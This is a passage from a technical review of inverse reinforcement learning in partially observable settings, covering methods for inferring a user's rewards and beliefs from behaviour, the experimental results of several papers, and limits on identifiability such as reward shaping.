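All three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If the user's policy is optimal, the true reward function passes every comparison, but a reward function can pass them all even when some other policy is better. Suppose a user always opens the left door in a variant of the tiger problem where the right door gives 10, the wrong door gives −10, listening gives −1, and the tiger moves to a random door after each opening. This user's belief stays at even odds, where opening either door is worth 0 on average and listening once before opening the left door anyway is worth −1. These rewards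 therefore pass the test. But if listening is correct 85% of the time and the discount factor is 0.75, a user who listened once and then opened the door where the tiger was not heard would gain 4.25 on average. The test does not detect this improvement because the controller has no node for opening the right-hand door after hearing the tiger on the left, and the user never reaches a belief at which such a node would be useful.

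### Picking one reward function

Many reward functions satisfy the inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere. To choose among them, Choi and Kim maximize

$$\sum \big[\text{value of the user's policy} - \text{value of the alternative}\big] - \lambda \sum_{s,a} |R(s,a)|,$$

where the first sum covers all the comparisons and no reward may exceed a fixed size. The first term is the margin, which favours reward functions that make the alternatives look clearly worse. The second favours sparse functions, in which most rewards are zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters. Rawat and Rust point out that Ramachandran and Amir gave the fully observed version of this rule a Bayesian interpretation. It finds the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

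This is a strong assumption about what people want. Suppose the observer of the umbrella user knows neither $k$ nor $L$, and compares each choice only with the opposite choice on the same morning. The margins are $0.63L - k$ after a forecast of rain and $k - 0.10L$ after a forecast of dry weather. Their sum is $0.53L$, which doesn't depend on $k$. With a light penalty, the rule makes $L$ as large as possible and then makes $k$ as small as the inequalities permit, so $L$ is 10.3 times $k$, while the user's true ratio is 5. An assistant with this reward function would pack the umbrella whenever the chance of rain was above 10%, but the user wants it only above 20%.

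*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) recommends keeping the whole set of utility functions that fit the data, instead of reporting a single estimate, and using that set to put limits on predictions. The approach draws on economic methods for consumers with a budget. For the umbrella user, the set would be every ratio from 1.58 to 10.33.

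### Results with a known controller

Choi and Kim tested the three methods on standard POMDP problems. In each case, they calculated a near-optimal controller for known rewards, hid the rewards, and tried to recover them.

| Problem | What the user can't see | States | New nodes or policies: one-step / dynamic programming / witness | Time with witness method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Which door hides the tiger | 2 | 375 / 75 / 39 | 0.03 s |
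| Row of four cells | Which of three identical cells they are in | 4 | 54 / 18 / 12 | 0.02 s |
| 5×5 grid | Their position, except for adjacent walls | 25 | 4,096 / 2,048 / 1,044 | 1.54 s |
| Heaven/Hell | Which of two exits is the good one, until they visit a priest | 20 | 4.6×10¹⁵ / 2.6×10¹⁴ / 3,260 | 6.20 s |
| Rock Sample | Which of three rocks are valuable | 129 | 32,768 / 2,048 / 634 | 3.77 s |

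Heaven/Hell has 11 signals, and only the witness method could handle it. On the other problems, all three methods found the same reward function with a suitable $\lambda$.

The numerical difference between that function and the true one can be a misleading measure of how close they are. Choi and Kim give two alternatives to the true tiger rewards. One lowers the prize from 10 to 5.68, and the best policy stays the same. The other raises the reward for listening from −1 to 3.05. It is numerically closer to the true rewards, but its best policy earns only 1.02 under them, compared with 1.93 for the true best policy. Choi and Kim therefore judge a learned reward function by the policy it leads to.

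By that measure, the method did perfectly on the first four problems. In Rock Sample, the learned policy fell 13.42 short of the user's 21.11. The user's policy was optimal for the learned rewards, but a much worse policy was also optimal for them, and the method doesn't check which of the two an assistant would follow.

A learned reward function can also score perfectly and still transfer poorly to new situations. In Heaven/Hell, the true reward is 1 for reaching heaven and −1 for reaching hell, but the learned function gives a reward of 1 for every step along the user's route, including the detour to the priest. Both lead to the same behaviour in the same maze. If someone told the user where heaven was, the detour would be pointless, but an assistant with the learned rewards would probably still make it, because those rewards mostly describe a habit.

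### Learning from recorded signals and actions

More often, the observer has only records of behaviour. Choi and Kim's methods for this case track the user's beliefs, which requires a record of the signals the user received as well as the user's actions. As in DemPref, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s,a) = \alpha \cdot \phi(s,a)$, with unknown weights $\alpha$.

The value of any policy $\pi$ is then $\alpha \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where the vector $\mu(\pi)$, called the feature expectation, gives the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. The observer estimates the user's vector, $\mu_E$, by averaging over the records. For the umbrella user, with carrying and getting soaked as the features, it is $(0.38, 0.06)$ per morning. Always carrying gives $(1, 0)$, and never carrying gives $(0, 0.3)$. The user's policy is at least as good as both if $L$ is between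 1.58 and 10.33 times $k$, the same limits as before.

The observer finds such alternatives as it goes along:

1. Guess the weights.
2. Solve the POMDP to find the best policy for them.
3. Add that policy to a list of alternatives.
4. Choose new weights that make the user's policy look better than everything on the list.
5. Repeat until the latest policy performs like the user's or the time runs out.

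The three versions differ in step 4. The first maximizes the sum of the differences in value at all the beliefs in the records, and doubles the penalty when an alternative beats the user. The second finds the weights, within a fixed overall size, that most clearly separate $\mu_E$ from the alternatives' feature expectations. The third approximates the second with a simple geometric projection. The last two rely on the fact that, when the weights are limited in size, two policies with similar feature expectations have similar values, whatever the true weights are.

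With 2,000 records for each problem, the learned policies earned the following under the true rewards:

| Problem | Number of features | User's policy | Value margin | Feature margin | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Heaven/Hell | 5 | 8.64 | 8.49 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 8.64 | 5.70 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Rock Sample | 11 | 21.11 | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 |
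| Rock Sample | 1,024 | 21.11 | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

The value-margin method is unreliable when there are many features because, as Choi and Kim explain, very wrong weights can still produce a small difference in value. The other two methods compare the features directly.

These methods did much better on Rock Sample than those that started with the user's complete controller. The features help, since the smallest set groups exactly the states and actions that have the same true reward. But the feature-margin and projection methods also did well with 1,024 features, almost one for every pair of state and action, probably because they solve the POMDP in every round, which shows what each candidate reward function would lead an assistant to do.

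Solving the POMDP so often also makes these methods slow. The tiger problem took 4 to 10 seconds, but Rock Sample with 1,024 features took between 3.7 and 8.7 hours. On average, 79% of the time was spent solving POMDPs, though Choi and Kim give a figure of more than 95% in their closing discussion. The intermediate problems can be harder than the original one because a half-learned reward function is often more complicated than the true one.

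### When the user knows more than the assistant

In Choi and Kim's work, the user and the observer have the same information. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, consider an assistant that learns from a better-informed user. Someone who knows a building walks straight to the exit, but a robot that sees only the nearest walls can't, even if it has the right reward function. The robot may have no available policy that matches the user's feature expectations.

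They also want to allow for users who make mistakes, which margin methods handle badly. Instead of looking for the largest margin, they look for the most random policy that still collects about the same features as the user. The idea is to assume nothing about the user beyond what the records show. They measure randomness by causal entropy,

$$H(\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(a_t \mid s_t)\big],$$

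which is high when the user's next action is hard to predict from the current state. Ordinary entropy, calculated over whole histories, also counts the randomness of the world. A model of a driver that maximized it would favour roads with unpredictable traffic just because they are unpredictable. Rawat and Rust note that the two measures agree when actions have certain outcomes, and that in fully observed problems maximizing causal entropy gives nearly the same model as the economists' softmax choice.

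The weights and the policy then solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\,\max_{\pi}\; H(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big).$$

The algorithm finds the best policy for a given set of weights. If that policy collects more of some feature than the user did, the algorithm lowers the feature's weight, and if the policy collects less, the algorithm raises the weight.

In an MDP, finding the policy is a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Under partial observability, the problem is no longer convex. An assistant without memory must act the same way in states that look alike, and this constraint multiplies two unknowns, how often it visits a state and what it does there. Djeumou and colleagues replace these products with linear approximations around the current policy and solve the resulting linear problem, allowing only small changes at each step. They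 then calculate the new policy's actual performance. If it is better, they keep the policy and allow larger changes next time. Otherwise they discard it and try smaller ones. The result is only a local optimum, so a very different policy might be better.

The assistant can also receive a task specification, which is a rule in temporal logic such as "never enter a trap", and the probability with which the rule must hold. The test used a maze of 14 cells in which the assistant sees only adjacent walls, six cells look identical, and moves sometimes go wrong. The reward depended on time taken, reaching the exit and falling into a trap. The assistant learned from ten demonstrations, given either by a user with the same limited view or by one who saw everything.

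Without a specification, an assistant with no memory earned 57% less when it learned from the fully informed user than when it learned from the less informed one. An assistant with ten memory nodes earned 18% less. When the specification required avoiding the traps at least 90% of the time, the user's extra knowledge made almost no difference. The fully informed user averaged 48.22 and the other 47.83, so seeing everything added little by itself. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from imitating someone whose behaviour depends on knowledge the assistant lacks.

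A specification helped more in some of their other problems than in others. In one, the assistant had to reach an exit without two moving guards detecting it. Without a specification, it learned a reward that depended almost entirely on avoiding the guards, and it stood still until one came near. With a rule to remain undetected until it reached the exit, it learned an optimal policy. In another problem, it had to intercept a fleeing player, and the specification didn't help because the features already expressed the whole task.

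A specification gives the assistant information about what the user wants that it doesn't get by watching. These results are therefore as much evidence about combining observation with instruction as about observation alone. DemPref similarly combines demonstrations with questions.

### Larger problems and longer memories

Djeumou and colleagues also compared their method of solving POMDPs with SARSOP, an established solver that plans over beliefs. Each entry gives the reward earned and the time taken, with a limit of an hour:

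| Problem | States | Djeumou and colleagues | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17 | 39.24 in 0.1 s | 47.83 in 0.24 s |
| Rocks | 550 | 19.68 in 12 s | 19.83 in 0.05 s |
| Intercept | 1,321 | 19.81 in 13 s | 19.81 in 81 s |
| Evade | 2,081 | 96.79 in 26 s | 95.28 in 3,600 s |
| Avoid | 19,797 | 9.72 in 3,503 s | No policy found |
| Evade, larger grid | 36,361 | 94.97 in 3,600 s | No policy found |

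SARSOP is better on small problems, although ten memory nodes raise the new method's score in the maze to 46.32. Only the new method finds a policy for the largest problems. The times are for solving a problem once with known rewards. Learning the rewards requires solving the problem again for each new set of weights, so learning could take many hours at 20,000 states, even though each round starts from the previous policy.

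A later version, *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), adds a simulated ground vehicle in a village, with 3,350 states. A person drove it to a destination ten times, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel. The learning vehicle saw only four grid cells in each direction and identified the terrain correctly 90% of the time. It stayed off the gravel when given a rule against driving on it before reaching the destination, but drove on it without the rule.

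The person had often driven on gravel too. Djeumou and colleagues treat this as a mistake because the true rewards they chose for the test penalize gravel heavily. An observer who didn't know those rewards couldn't tell whether the driver was careless or didn't mind gravel very much. In this experiment, the rule determined the answer in advance. The method also requires the observer to know how the world changes and how reliable the signals are.

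Some tasks, such as checking several places in a certain order, need a reward function that depends on the past. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer such rewards by learning a reward machine, a graph that tracks which events have happened and sets the rewards accordingly. The observer doesn't see the user's position in the graph and knows only how likely the user is to take each action in each state after each possible sequence of events.

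Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences up to a finite length are enough to recover the machine, except for differences that this kind of data can't reveal. The length depends on the number of states and an upper limit on the machine's size. Their algorithm turns the data into logical constraints and searches for a machine that satisfies them all. The user in their model sees the full state of the world, so the hidden part is the user's progress through the task, not a belief.

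Krishnamurthy also considers an uncertain user, but only in stopping problems, where the user gathers signals until ready to commit to a final choice, like someone listening for the tiger before opening a door. The observer then has to reconstruct only the costs of continuing and stopping.

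## Estimating beliefs and preferences together

Choi and Kim's observer can work out what the user believes because it has a record of the signals the user received. Often nobody keeps such a record. For example, the umbrella user may read the forecast in private, and the observer then can't tell whether they believe the chance of rain is 63% or 10%. With $L = 2$, going without the umbrella loses 1.26 on average at the higher chance and 0.19 at the lower. With $L = 5$, it loses 3.16 or 0.48. Carrying the umbrella loses 1, so a user with either value of $L$ carries it exactly when the forecast is for rain, on 38% of mornings. If the user is perfectly consistent, the observer can narrow $L$ only to the range found earlier, from about 1.6 to 10.3.

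An observer that ignores the forecast does worse. If it assumes that the user always believes the chance of rain is 30% and chooses by softmax with $\beta = 2$, the value of $L$ that best fits 38% is about 2.5. An assistant with that estimate would pack the umbrella only when the chance of rain was above 40%, but the user with $L = 5$ wants it packed whenever the chance is above 20%.

The observer could detect its mistake from the weather. The user carries the umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. A user with no forecast would carry it equally often on both, so this user must know something about the coming weather. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's lemma, where the user and observer both see the state, outcomes are not evidence about preferences, but here the rain is evidence about the forecast the user read.

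Some inconsistency in the user's choices also helps an observer who knows $\beta$ distinguish between users with different values of $L$. With $\beta = 2$ and the private forecast, a user with $L = 5$ carries the umbrella on 54% of mornings and a user with $L = 2$ on 34%, because users make more mistakes when the options are nearly tied.

### When the user and the observer see the same signals

*Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) estimates the user's rewards and the workings of the world from the same records. In its model, neither the user nor the observer sees the state, but both see the same signals. In the umbrella example, the observer would read the forecast too. Of what the user sees, the observer would miss only a private influence on the reward of each action, such as a heavy bag. The observer also does not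 know at first how the hidden state changes or produces signals.

This is the economists' reading of softmax choice. Chang and colleagues fix the scale of the Gumbel distribution at 1, which removes $\beta$ and measures rewards in units of the private influences. The long-run value of action $a$, given the latest signal $z$ and the belief $b$, is then

$$Q(z,b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(z,s,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z,b,a)\,\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(z',b',a')},$$

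where $b'$ is the belief after the next signal $z'$. This is a soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation would have the value of the best next action in place of the logarithm. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the best is worth 1, but the logarithm is 1.31. The difference arises because the user will know the private influences when the time comes and can take the second action whenever they favour it. (This assumes that the influences average zero; any other average adds the same amount to every action.) Chang and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution, and a program can find it by applying the right-hand side repeatedly.

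Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown rewards and $\omega$ for the unknown workings of the world. For a given $\omega$ and initial belief, the observer can recompute the user's belief at every step with Bayes' rule. The log-likelihood of a record, apart from its starting point, is

$$\sum_t \Big[\underbrace{\log P_\omega(z_{t+1} \mid z_t,b_t,a_t)}_{\text{signals}} + \underbrace{\log \pi_{\theta,\omega}(a_t \mid z_t,b_t)}_{\text{actions}}\Big].$$

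The signal term doesn't depend on the rewards, which suggests an estimator with two stages:

1. Find the $\omega$ that makes the recorded signals most probable.
2. Use it to calculate the user's beliefs throughout the records.
3. Guess $\theta$, solve the soft Bellman equation, and calculate the probability of each recorded action.
4. Adjust $\theta$ to make those actions more probable, and repeat from step 3 until the improvement stops.

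The first stage produces the beliefs, and the second estimates the rewards. Chang and colleagues prove that the adjustments in step 4 converge, though possibly to a local optimum instead of the best $\theta$ overall. They assume a known initial belief but show that its influence fades as the record gets longer.

This estimator calculates what a user who understood the world correctly would believe after seeing the signals, rather than inferring beliefs from the user's behaviour. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. Even the full log-likelihood relies on this assumption, because the same $\omega$ describes both the world and the user's idea of it.

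### Bus engines

Chang and colleagues applied their estimator to a well-known set of economic data, which John Rust had used in 1987 to study when a bus company replaces its engines. Each month, a manager either carries out routine maintenance on an engine or replaces it. Rust's model treats the engine's mileage as the whole state. Chang and colleagues add a hidden condition, good or bad, which the manager has to judge from the mileage. Their estimates for one group of buses were:

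| | Good engine | Bad engine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in the same condition for another month | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Chance of adding one step of 2,500 miles in a month | 34% | 76% |
| Chance of adding two steps | 59% | 6% |
| Monthly maintenance at 300,000 miles, in 1985 dollars | About $28 | $120 |

Suppose the manager thinks an engine is equally likely to be good or bad. With these estimates, a month in which the bus adds only one step lowers the probability of a good engine to 0.30, and a month with two steps raises it to 0.86. The manager can therefore make different decisions about two engines with the same mileage. In a model based on mileage alone, that difference can only come from private influences.

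The log-likelihood rose from −4,495 in Rust's model to −3,819, an improvement of 15% (Chang and colleagues report 17.7% because they divide by the new figure). But the total includes both the signal term and the action term, and most of the improvement probably comes from predicting mileage better rather than from explaining the manager's choices. Replacements are rare, and a bus that covers few miles one month tends to do so the next, which Rust's model doesn't allow for. The cost estimate for good engines is also imprecise, with a standard error as large as the estimate.

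Simulated data give clearer evidence about preferences, because the true costs are known. Chang and colleagues simulated 3,000 buses for 100 months, with a maintenance cost of 0.2 for good engines and 1.2 for bad ones, and a replacement cost of 9.243. Their estimator recovered both maintenance costs to the precision reported and estimated the replacement cost at 9.231. A model that ignored the engines' hidden condition estimated a replacement cost of 9.811 and a single maintenance cost of 1.1, which is close to the true cost for bad engines but more than five times the true cost for good ones.

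### Users who are wrong about the world

Rational expectations can fail even in the umbrella example. Suppose the user with $L = 5$ underestimates the forecast's accuracy and thinks it is right only 60% of the time. The user's belief in rain is then 0.39 after a forecast of rain and 0.22 after a forecast of dry weather. Both are above 0.2, so this user carries the umbrella every day. An observer who assumed that the user knew the forecast's true accuracy would conclude that $L$ was above 10.3.

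In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) assume that the user acts optimally according to the user's own model of the task, which may be wrong. The unknown parameters can describe what the user values, how the user thinks actions change the world, and how reliable the user thinks the signals are. The observer sees the state of the world and the user's actions but not the user's beliefs, and may not see the signals either.

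Instead of solving a new POMDP for every guess, as Choi and Kim do, Daptardar and colleagues train one neural network in advance on a whole family of possible users. The network takes a belief and a set of parameters, and returns the action that a user with those parameters would take. Fitting a particular user then requires no further planning:

1. Guess the user's parameters.
2. Fill in each missing signal with the most probable one, given the true state.
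3. Calculate the beliefs that those signals would have produced.
4. Use the network to find how probable the user's actions were.
5. Adjust the parameters to make the actions more probable, and repeat.

Step 2 is a shortcut, since a full calculation would average over every possible sequence of signals. In the umbrella example, the shortcut would assume that the forecast was right every day. With $L = 5$ and $\beta = 2$, a rainy morning without the umbrella would have a probability of about 1%. Averaging over the two possible forecasts raises this to 16%, because the forecast the user read may well have been wrong. The shortcut should do less harm when the user gets a steady stream of signals with small errors, as people do when they sense their own movement.

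The test task comes from neuroscience. A user moves through a virtual world towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly and disappears, and earns a reward for stopping close enough to it. The user must track the firefly's position using uncertain information about their own movement. In the one-dimensional version, the user gets no signals after the flash and can only move left, move right or stop. The estimated position shifts with each move, and its uncertainty grows. The two-dimensional version adds turning, continuous control and noisy signals.

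Daptardar and colleagues simulated users with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters from the users' actions. In the one-dimensional task, nearly all the true values were within the 95% error bars. The results were similar in two dimensions, where the estimated beliefs also closely followed the simulated users' actual beliefs. But the parameters in these tests describe how strongly the controls act and how much random disturbance there is. The tests therefore show that the method can recover a user's beliefs when the goal is known, but not that it can separate unknown beliefs from unknown preferences. The simulated users also came from the family of users that the network was trained on, and a real person might not match any user in that family.

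### Estimating what the user believes at each moment

Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, do test both together. They also assume that the observer sees less. In a study of how people reach for objects, for example, a camera records where the arm goes but not the person's muscle commands, sensations or beliefs. (They note that a 2020 version of inverse rational control, by Kwon and colleagues, still requires a record of the control signals.)

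Their observer keeps a probability distribution over what the user might believe. If it rains, the observer of the umbrella user gives a probability of 0.8 to the user having believed in a 63% chance of rain and 0.2 to a 10% chance, before taking the user's choice into account. When beliefs persist from one decision to the next, this distribution has to be updated as well. The user's next belief depends on the present state and belief, along with chance. If $x_t$ is the observed state, a candidate set of parameters therefore predicts

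$$p(x_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid x_t, b_t)\; p(b_t \mid x_{1:t})\, db_t.$$

The observer compares the predicted state with the true state, which gives one factor of the likelihood. It then uses the true state to revise its distribution over the user's belief. After going through the whole record, it adjusts the parameters and starts again. The integral has an exact solution only in simple systems, so Straub and colleagues treat the system as linear near the observed path and represent the uncertainty with Gaussian distributions.

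They tested the method on simulated data from four tasks. In each, they drew 100 sets of parameters, simulated 50 movements for each set, and estimated two costs (effort and speed at the end of the movement) and two levels of noise (in the user's movements and in the user's perception). For comparison, they used a maximum causal entropy method that assumes the user sees the full state. The median errors, as a percentage of the true value, were:

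| Task | Straub and colleagues | Method that assumes full observation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 11% | 93% |
| Navigating to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

The comparison method had to work from estimated control signals. In the reaching task, its noise estimates were poor even when Straub and colleagues supplied the true control signals, so the missing signals were not its only problem.

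Another experiment shows how ignoring beliefs can lead an observer to infer a preference the user doesn't have. A simulated user has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. The user can judge their position less accurately the further they are from the light, so they walk towards it first and then turn back to the target. Someone who liked being in the light might take the same path. Straub and colleagues gave the user no liking for the light and simulated 100 walks. Their method correctly attributed the detour to poor perception, with estimates close to the true values. The comparison method found the target but also inferred that the user wanted to be on the bright side of the room. An assistant relying on this inference might keep leading the user to the light even when the user knew exactly where they were.

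The method suits beliefs with a single peak. In the tiger problem, a user who thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door has a belief with two peaks, and a bell curve would put the most likely position between the doors. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results in such cases. They also doubt that the method will work with many parameters, because the optimization can get stuck and several combinations of parameter values may fit equally well.

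### False beliefs and temptation

A user's mistakes may come from inconsistency over time rather than false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers both causes. An example of inconsistency is a smoker who wishes to quit but smokes every day. An observer who treats this inconsistency as random error will conclude that the smoker prefers smoking.

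They model such users with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ is the strength of discounting. Someone who discounts this way may prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, yet prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the \$100. A "naive" user doesn't expect to change their mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it. The observer infers a joint distribution over the user's utilities, initial beliefs, strength of discounting, consistency, and whether they are naive or sophisticated.

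Their example is a small map with a vegetarian cafe, two branches of a donut store and a noodle shop. One person takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. The model explains this as naive planning, where the person liked the cafe slightly better but didn't foresee the temptation. Another person takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids this donut store, as a sophisticated planner would.

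If the noodle shop is on the longer route and closed, the person may also have taken that route because they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The joint distribution then links belief and preference. If the person was confident that the shop was open, the detour makes sense only if they liked noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, the detour isn't evidence of how much they like noodles.

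Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the user knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. The explanations people rated highest were that the user gave in to temptation on the direct route and avoided it on the longer one.
- They gave 71 others no information about the user's knowledge or preferences and asked them to explain one of the two trips. People mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation fits these trips only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.
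- They showed 50 people three trips by the same user, two ending at a donut store and one at the cafe. Of these people, 54% thought the user preferred the cafe, and the model gave this a probability of 0.59. A model without temptation concluded that the user preferred donuts.

The last result is weaker than it looks, because the margin of error that Evans and colleagues give, 7 percentage points, already includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 answers gives a margin of about 14. The result still counts against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the favourite, since nearly everyone would then have said donuts. None of the experiments shows that the inferences are correct, because there was no real user whose preferences the researchers could check. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

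### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

When beliefs and preferences are both unknown, it helps to watch the user make a choice where their preferences are obvious. If the observer already knew that $L = 5$, it could infer from the user carrying the umbrella that they put the chance of rain above 20%. It could then use that estimate to interpret another choice made the same morning, such as whether to hang out the washing. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that takes this approach with professional tennis players. Because a server presumably wants to win the game, the researchers could infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances.

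*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses the same idea to learn rewards from people who misunderstand how their actions work. The users see the full state but may be wrong about $T$, the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The observer first watches the user perform tasks with known rewards and looks for the version of $T$ that makes the user's actions most probable under softmax choice. It then uses that version to infer the rewards in new tasks.

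Observing a single known task isn't enough to infer the user's beliefs, because the observer could explain anything the user did by supposing they think every action leads straight to the goal. With several goals, the same mistaken belief has to explain the user's behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that the user only expects outcomes that some action could really produce.

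Reddy and colleagues gave users in simulated grid worlds a badly wrong idea of how movement works. Standard IRL, which assumes that users understand the world, failed to learn the rewards. The same algorithm recovered them accurately when it used a model of the user's mistaken beliefs that had been learned beforehand. Estimating the rewards and the mistaken model together did better than chance but much worse than learning the mistaken model first. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the user's model too hard to learn. This is discouraging for an assistant that only watches, since it needs some occasions when it already knows what the user wants.

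In another study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. From unassisted play with nine known landing sites, the program learned a model in which the game runs more slowly than it does. It then used this model to work out where the player expected an action to take the craft, and substituted the action that would actually take it there.

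With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The craft also moved 30% more slowly, which may have made the game easier whether or not the assistant had inferred the players' beliefs correctly. The assistant inferred only where players expected to go next, not what they wanted overall, so the study supports the method for learning beliefs more than the one for learning rewards.

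### How errors in beliefs become errors in rewards

Whatever method the observer uses, its estimate of the user's beliefs will be somewhat wrong. Suppose the umbrella user believes the chance of rain is 30% and has $L = 5$, but the observer thinks the user believes it is 25%. If the observer knows $\beta$ and $k$, it can infer from the user's choices that $pL = 1.5$. It then divides 1.5 by 0.25 and concludes that $L = 6$. Watching for longer makes the estimate of $pL$ more precise but doesn't correct the observer's estimate of the user's belief, so the error in $L$ remains.

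Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Their data are people's judgements of which of two recorded histories is better, rather than observations of a user's choices. The system uses an imperfect model of the world to calculate beliefs about the hidden states in each history, then estimates the rewards that best explain the judgements. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the judgements depend on the beliefs a correct model would give.

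Each new signal passes through the imperfect model and adds a new error to the belief. If $\hat b_t$ is the calculated belief and $b_t$ the correct one, the average distance between them satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat b_t - b_t\| \;\leq\; \frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c, \qquad \alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_O).$$

The constant $c$ is the error added at each step, and it is proportional to the errors in the model. The coefficient $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap when the world starts from different states, and $\kappa_O$ measures how much the signals from different states overlap. Both range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). If $\alpha$ is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the total error never exceeds $c/(1-\alpha)$.

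This condition holds easily when each day's weather is independent of the last, because $\kappa_P$ is then 1 and yesterday's error has no effect today. It fails in the tiger problem, where the tiger stays in place while the user listens, so $\kappa_P$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 3.1. It also fails for the bus engines, where the estimates give an $\alpha$ of about 2.5. Errors may not build up in these cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict when the state changes slowly or predictably, which is when keeping track of a belief is most useful.

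For rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ features, they then show that, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error in the weights is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\varepsilon$ limits the average belief error in each history. More comparisons reduce only the $\sqrt{d/N}$ part. Once $N$ is well above $1/\varepsilon$, again ignoring constants, improving the model of the world lowers the limit more than collecting further judgements does. Halving the belief error reduces its part of the limit by about 29%. The actual error may be much smaller, since this is an upper limit.

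They checked this with simulated comparisons, using 10 to 50,000 judgements and setting the average belief error directly, at values from 0.05 to 0.30. The error in the rewards fell as the number of judgements rose, and it was generally larger when the belief error was larger. In a separate experiment, they calculated beliefs using slightly wrong models of worlds with 20 hidden states, chosen so that $\alpha$ was below 1. Over 25 steps, the belief error rose and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts.

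## What observed behaviour cannot reveal

Some errors in the inferred rewards shrink as the observer collects more data. Others remain no matter how long it watches, because a user with different preferences would have behaved exactly the same way. Researchers call a reward function identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would rule out every other reward function.

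The argument from behaviour to preferences has four premises:

1. The user pursues a stable reward function.
2. The observer knows what the user believes.
3. The observer knows how the user makes mistakes.
4. The data cover enough situations.

None of these four premises is certain in practice, and each one, if false, allows a different set of wrong answers about the user's preferences. Even when all four are true, some alternative answers still fit the observed behaviour.

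### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

If a user is indifferent between all outcomes, anything they do is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is true under any constant reward function. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

If the user's choices follow a softmax rule, the observer can rule out a constant reward function unless the user picks every action equally often. But the observer can't determine the scale of the rewards if $\beta$ is also unknown. A user with $k = 1$, $L = 5$ and $\beta = 2$ behaves exactly like one with $k = 2$, $L = 10$ and $\beta = 1$. An assistant that serves one person doesn't need to distinguish between these cases. But if it has one umbrella to give to two housemates, it can't work out from each one's ratio of $L$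 to $k$ who would be worse off getting soaked.

Reward shaping is a less obvious transformation, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It lets the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well, and changes it to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The function $\Phi$, called the potential, can assign any number to each state. Along a path, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the discounted total changes only by $-\Phi$ of the starting state. This change is the same for every action the user could take there.

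Suppose a user walks from home over a bridge to a café, where the trip ends. Arriving earns a reward of 10, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. Now suppose the rewards are changed using a potential of 100 for the bridge and 0 for the other places. Stepping onto the bridge then earns 90, going on to the café earns −90, and turning back earns −100. The trip to the café is still worth $90 - 0.9 \times 90 = 9$, and walking to the bridge and back is still worth 0. The user's walks therefore fit both the original rewards, which reflect only a liking for the café, and the changed ones.

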